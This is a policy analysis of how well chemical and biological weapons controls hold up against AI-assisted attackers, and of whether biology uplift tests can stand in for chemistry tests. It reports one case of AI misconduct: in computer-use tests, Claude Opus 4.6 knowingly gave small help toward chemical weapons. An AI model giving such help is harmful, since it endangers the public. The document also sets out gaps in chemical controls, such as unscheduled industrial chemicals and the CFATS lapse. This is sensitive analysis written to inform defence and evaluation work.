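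Controls on the bioscience supply chain are still far from complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. One is that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, so the present share is presumably lower. As far as Monrad, Janika and Tessa can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

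### Whom the chemical controls reach

The Chemical Weapons Convention is strongest against states. Its inspectors visit facilities that governments have declared, and an individual working in secret would not declare a lab. The AI companies' thresholds mostly concern novices and small teams, whom the convention reaches indirectly by requiring members to criminalize private chemical weapons and restrict trade in scheduled chemicals. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks don't show how well these measures work, since the convention came into force two years after the cult released sarin in Tokyo.

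The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention largely leave out common industrial chemicals. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, is on none of them because water treatment and industry need it in large amounts. Using it to kill people still breaks the convention, which bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. But declarations and inspections follow the schedules, so there is little to stop an attacker beforehand. The schedules do cover nerve agents, so the gap is widest for chemicals that are less deadly by weight. These can still kill many people if enough is released, as happened at Bhopal.

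The United States also lost its main security rules for chemical plants on July 28, 2023, when Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expire. The standards, which began in 2007, required high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. The programme monitored more than 300 chemicals, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. CISA, the agency in charge, has since had no power to inspect sites or enforce the rules, as its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* confirms.

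Congress had not restored CFATS by September 2026, when its watchdog, GAO, published the review *Chemical Security*. Before the lapse, the programme covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities and continuously checked about 500,000 people against the terrorist watchlist. The checks cost only about $500,000 a year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, had 214 people supporting chemical security in fiscal year 2024 and 52 the year after. GAO recommended that CISA offer companies a voluntary way to have their workers checked, but CISA did not agree. The FBI vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens in American laboratories, so biological controls are now tighter than chemical ones for vetting.

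The lapse of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) probably makes little difference to a novice trying to buy small amounts, because CFATS applied to about 7% of facilities and dealt more with theft, sabotage and insiders than with ordinary sales. The lapse matters more for an organized group that might get someone inside a plant. Export licences and the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention still apply, but chemical controls are a good deal weaker against small attackers in the United States than the comparison of treaties suggests.

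### When the attacker has expert advice

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, lists hands-on experience and specialized equipment, along with materials, among the historical barriers to chemical attacks. The advisers think that AI tools for planning chemical syntheses can lower the technical barriers. But these tools can't supply restricted precursors, so controls on materials should matter more as knowledge becomes easier to get, unless AI also helps people evade them.

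Hersman and Nelson write that AI can help people bypass export controls and hide their tracks, allowing anyone to get round international rules undetected. "Anyone" is too strong, and they give no example. Their milder claim, that AI can help people evade controls, is plausible because export rules are public and complicated, and models are good at explaining complicated rules. But a supplier who checks a buyer's identity and purpose can still refuse the sale, even if the buyer has had good advice.

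The best-known evidence that AI could undermine chemical controls concerns the lists of restricted chemicals. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described using a drug-design model to search for toxic molecules. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, including known nerve agents. Chaudhry and Klein report that most of the new compounds and their key precursors were on no government watch-list, and infer that such systems could generate thousands of novel chemical weapons.

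Nobody made any of the new molecules that Urbina's model generated, so the experiment did not show that they are as toxic as predicted, that anyone could produce them, or that they would remain stable long enough to use. Attackers also have many known poisons to choose from, and Aum's difficulty was making and spreading one. Urbina's model was also a specialist tool, so the result is limited evidence about the general-purpose chatbots that the safety frameworks mostly cover.

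The experiment does expose a weakness in controlling chemicals by list. The convention bans unlisted poisons as weapons too, but suppliers and customs officers need a list to work from, and lists tend to be updated in response to events. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The OPCW advisers warn that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. They want the organisation to use AI to find these gaps before an attacker does.

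The working group began in January 2025 with a one-year mandate. That year the OPCW's Director-General told the Scientific Advisory Board that AI remained a priority, but asked it to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). In their 2026 report, the advisers also worry about cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments for remote customers. Someone who sends in a design need never handle the chemicals, so watching who buys chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture". They recommend a list of warning signs to help governments recognize AI misuse.

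The advisers also acknowledge that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Its inspectors, who make the chemical treaty stronger, therefore can't require an AI company to test or restrict anything. Those decisions are left to the company and to national law.

DNA screening is under the same pressure. Monrad and colleagues say that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches, and that screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough because there are new ways of assembling DNA. They have championed screening for years, but would give it a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

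It matters which controls AI weakens. Suppose, for example, that 100 people attempt a chemical attack and 100 attempt a biological one, all with a model's help, and that half of them would give up if the model refused.

| Type of attack | Share that outside controls stop | Attacks if the model helps | Attacks that refusals prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, controls intact | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| Biological, controls intact | 50% | 50 | 25 |
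| Chemical, controls weakened by AI advice | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| Biological, controls weakened by AI advice | 20% | 80 | 40 |

With both chemical and biological controls intact, model refusals prevent five times as many biological attacks as chemical ones. If AI advice weakens both sets of controls, refusals prevent only twice as many, and if it weakens only the chemical controls, they prevent barely more biological attacks than chemical ones. Strong outside controls therefore justify less concern about chemical weapons only as long as AI advice doesn't weaken those controls. A company that relies on export controls to stop chemical attackers should at least check whether its model helps people evade them.

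Some work on control points outside the model leaves chemistry out. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published an article on DNA screening and biological risk in President Biden's 2023 order on AI (linked in a gene synthesis briefing by the advocacy group ARI, 2026), but does not seem to have published a chemical counterpart. Cloud laboratories would be a good place to start including chemistry, because checks on who is using them and why could catch both chemical and biological attackers.

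### Defences after an attack

Chemical and biological attacks also differ in what defenders can do afterwards. A large chemical attack is usually obvious within minutes or hours. Rescuers have to treat the victims and clean up the site, but the attack is soon over. A transmissible pathogen can spread for days before anyone notices, and health authorities must then identify and contain it, perhaps in dozens of countries at once.

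Each of those steps can fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Such poor later defences make it more important to stop an attack before it starts, which favours strict biological safeguards in AI models.

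However, vaccines, masks and isolation can save many lives after a pandemic has begun, whereas a nerve agent can kill people before much help arrives. Defence against a chemical attack therefore depends mostly on preventing it, and a model's refusal may be one of the few chances to do so. This is a good reason to keep chemical safeguards, but it doesn't outweigh the danger of an outbreak that escapes containment and kills for years. The contrast also doesn't apply to anthrax, which health authorities must detect and treat quickly but hardly need to contain.

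Governments and AI companies are now putting money and effort into biological defence. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is a plan for earlier warning of biological threats, faster development of treatments and vaccines against them, and better response. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) covers similar topics and mentions chemical weapons only as part of CBRN.

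Much of this work would be useful even without an attack. Gronvall, whom 王 quotes, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness because they help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. As these defences improve, biosecurity will depend less on AI safeguards. But a vaccine for a new disease takes months to develop and distribute, and a fast-moving pathogen could kill a great many people in that time.

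## What is known about AI help, and whether biology tests can stand in for chemistry tests

OpenAI uses its biology tests to judge chemical risk as well as biological risk. This makes sense only if biology results are a good proxy for chemical risk. For that, a model's abilities in the two fields have to rise together, and the biology tests have to signal danger no later than chemistry tests would.

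### How a proxy can fail

The condition about timing is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's abilities in biology and chemistry always have the same score on a scale from 0 to 100. The model becomes useful for chemical weapons at 40 and for biological weapons at 60, where the company sets its alarm. Between 40 and 60, the model would be useful for chemical weapons without setting off the alarm.

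| Model | Ability | Useful for biological weapons? | Useful for chemical weapons? | Biology alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | No | No | Silent, correctly |
| B | 50 | No | Yes | Silent, and misses the chemical risk |
| C | 70 | Yes | Yes | Sounds, correctly |

The proxy misses model B even though the two abilities are perfectly correlated. If chemical help became useful at 80 instead of 40, the proxy would miss nothing, and its only error would be to trigger unneeded chemical safeguards on models between 60 and 80. The company could also lower its alarm to 40, but it would need a chemistry test to know that 40 was right. A company therefore has to test chemistry at least once before relying on a proxy, which can then replace repeat tests.

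It isn't clear whether AI help will become useful first for chemical or for biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that written instructions get an attacker further in chemistry than in biology. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), skill in carrying out complex procedures is one of the main barriers for novices in biology, and a chatbot can't easily teach that skill. But good chemical advice may be of little use to someone who can't buy restricted precursors.

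The technical steps differ between kinds of weapon, and Hersman and Nelson argue that each kind therefore needs its own tests. But results on one test can predict results on another even when the questions differ, as marks in mathematics predict marks in physics fairly well. Finding out whether biology results predict chemistry results in the same way requires evidence from both fields.

### Biology: exams, plans and laboratory work

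Models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts. The groups were small, though: 10 people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific training did the coding tasks. Everyone worked on a computer.

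Planning an attack is a harder test than answering questions. In a 2024 study, the research organization RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023. In 2025, two RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that safety assessments were underestimating the risk, partly because the assessments assumed that an attacker needs hands-on knowledge that no text can convey.

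The best evidence on hands-on knowledge comes from a laboratory trial by Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use.

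Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

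The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of what current models can do. It is much stronger evidence that a model with a high exam score won't necessarily make a novice competent in the laboratory.

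Novices failing a biology test is also weak evidence that they would fail at chemistry. If they fail because they can't keep cells alive, their failure is no evidence of whether they could follow a chemical procedure, which involves no cells. The more realistic a biology test is, the more its result depends on skills that chemists don't need. A written test of general scientific reasoning might well be a better proxy for chemistry than a biology laboratory trial, even though the trial is better evidence about biology.

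### Chemistry: mostly exams

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with chemistry relevant to weapons, though private trials may exist. The contractor Signature Science (2026) advertises that it designs tests of both biological and chemical laboratory uplift, but gives no results.

Knowledge tests are easier to find. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave models a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons. Human experts score 43.3% on this test, and every model scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 79.4%, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 78.9% and 77.2%.

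These scores are high, but they measure recall and reasoning about facts that are often already public. A model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to guide anyone through a synthesis that keeps going wrong. In biology, models beat virologists on written tests in the same year that novices using them mostly failed in the laboratory. Without a similar trial in chemistry, nobody knows whether the gap between test scores and practical help is as large there. The Shanghai scores do support the idea that models' knowledge of the two fields rises together, because models now beat experts in both.

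The Shanghai study also found that most models failed to refuse dangerous chemical questions properly. This finding is about safeguards rather than ability, but a company that tests mainly biology may train its model to refuse biological questions, see good results on its tests and not notice that the chemical refusals are weak.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons development in tests where it operated a computer. The disclosure doesn't show that the help would have made a difference to an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised for specialists in chemical risks in 2026, though hiring is only a first step towards testing.

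### A study of both fields

Amazon ran what seems to be the only published controlled study to cover both chemistry and biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in all four CBRN domains, using either a pre-release model or ordinary internet search. One group planned without the model, then revised its plans with it. In both the chemical and biological scenarios, a lone attacker had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

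The study counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved at least one measure by 10% of its range, the improvement was statistically significant, and both held for new plans as well as revised ones.

| Domain | Rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
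| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

The first three columns of figures cover only work done with the model's help. Each of the two chances is the lowest average given by any group of graders.

On the main question, the biology result was a correct guide to the chemistry result, since neither domain showed material uplift. But a company that had tested only biology would have missed the radiological result. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, so it would have been the worst early warning in this study. Amazon added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem, and the revised model then passed the same tests.

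The other measures suggest that chemistry could cross a threshold before biology does. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level more than three times as often in chemistry as in biology. The chemical plans also passed the study's benchmark for mass casualties, which Gupta and colleagues based on how often past attacks succeeded, while the biological plans fell below theirs. The model came close to the threshold for material uplift when people used it to revise the operational side of their chemical plans, such as avoiding the police, but it gave no measurable help with the chemistry itself.

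There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Different experts graded each domain, so the chemists may have been more generous than the biologists. Chemical plans might also look more likely to succeed because chemical attacks are easier, with or without AI. The participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and a $7,500 attack on 100 people is much smaller than the pandemic that makes companies put biology first. Still, Gupta and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own evaluation, and their results are the most direct evidence available against relying on a proxy.

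Biology tests are also a weak substitute for chemistry tests because a company can deliberately change a model's behaviour in one domain, as Amazon's fix shows. If the company removes dangerous biology from the training data, or trains the model to avoid the subject, the model's biology scores will fall while its chemistry ability stays much the same. A low biology score then no longer shows that the model is safe in chemistry, even if the two abilities rose together in the original model. A virology test would also have revealed nothing about a specialist model like the one in Urbina's drug-design experiment.

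### What the companies publish

AI companies publish some findings about chemistry. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers all four CBRN domains, using multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red teaming, in which experts play the attacker. Google found that in chemistry, as in biology, the model mainly saved time by gathering public information quickly. Its answers lacked the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need. Outside testers who examined chemical and biological risks found some time savings for people with technical training, but little or even negative value for people with less training.

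Google publishes some of the multiple-choice scores and describes the other results in words, so readers can't see how close chemistry came to any limit. Although Google tests chemistry separately, it had to rely on biology for the most realistic part of its assessment. The only laboratory evidence it cites is preliminary results from the Panoplia trial, which was about biology.

Anthropic has published less on chemistry, although it has recently done more. All the tests in its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 are biological. Another card from before the current thresholds has less than a page on chemical risks and about twelve pages on biology, according to its table of contents. In 2026, two specialists in defence against chemical weapons tested Claude Mythos Preview. They found it useful but incapable of novel insights, much as in biology, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary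 of that part of the model's system card. The card lists two uplift trials, both in biology.

The difference is still large in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its automated tests all cover biology. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts average 0.22. For chemistry, the card reports no equivalent scores, only the opinions of three experts who red-teamed the model.

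Two of the three chemists thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, which matches the wording for 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4. The third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Two of the chemists therefore seem to have rated the model above the biology experts' median score of 2, which is the opposite of what would support a biology-first policy. But with only three chemists, one more opinion could easily change this comparison, and such a wide disagreement should have been a reason to ask more of them.

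The small number matters because Anthropic's judgements are getting harder to call. When it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it based its decision on weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement, a lack of new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These weaknesses are general and probably affect chemistry too, which supports using biology tests as a proxy at this threshold.

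The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that the model again fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. The passages he quotes describe two exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the rare-earth task was mainly chemistry, the similar numbers are mild evidence that the model's usefulness is rising in both fields. But neither exercise measured help with a chemical weapon, and participants can misjudge what they could have done alone.

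OpenAI gives a single verdict for its joint "Biological and Chemical domain", where it treated the thinking version of GPT-5 as High, as it had ChatGPT agent. A reader can't tell whether the model would have reached High on chemistry alone. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by McCaslin and others, who proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests and found no model report that fully met it. Poor reporting is therefore a problem in biology too, but readers have far more biology results to examine.

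### Which models the proxy could miss

For the strongest models, the missed alarm in the simple example is no longer the main worry at the lower thresholds. OpenAI treats its leading models as High, and Anthropic treats its own as having reached CB-1, so the joint safeguards should already be in place. Both companies made these decisions before they were sure the models had reached the thresholds, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, and this caution largely makes up for the lack of chemistry tests.

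Even if a model's abilities in biology and chemistry are closely correlated, biology tests can't fully replace chemistry tests, because a company needs chemists and chemistry tests to decide which chemical questions to block. A biology test can suggest that a model is strong enough to need a filter, but it can't show where in chemistry the model's help is most useful. A filter that is too narrow will miss dangerous requests, and one that is too broad will obstruct students and industrial chemists.

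Using biology tests as a proxy for chemistry tests could do more harm with models that stay below the biology threshold, such as smaller models and those from newer companies. Many of these have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, has separate sections on biological and chemical weapons. Developers of such models have good reason to test chemistry separately, because if they miss a chemical risk, they can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded.
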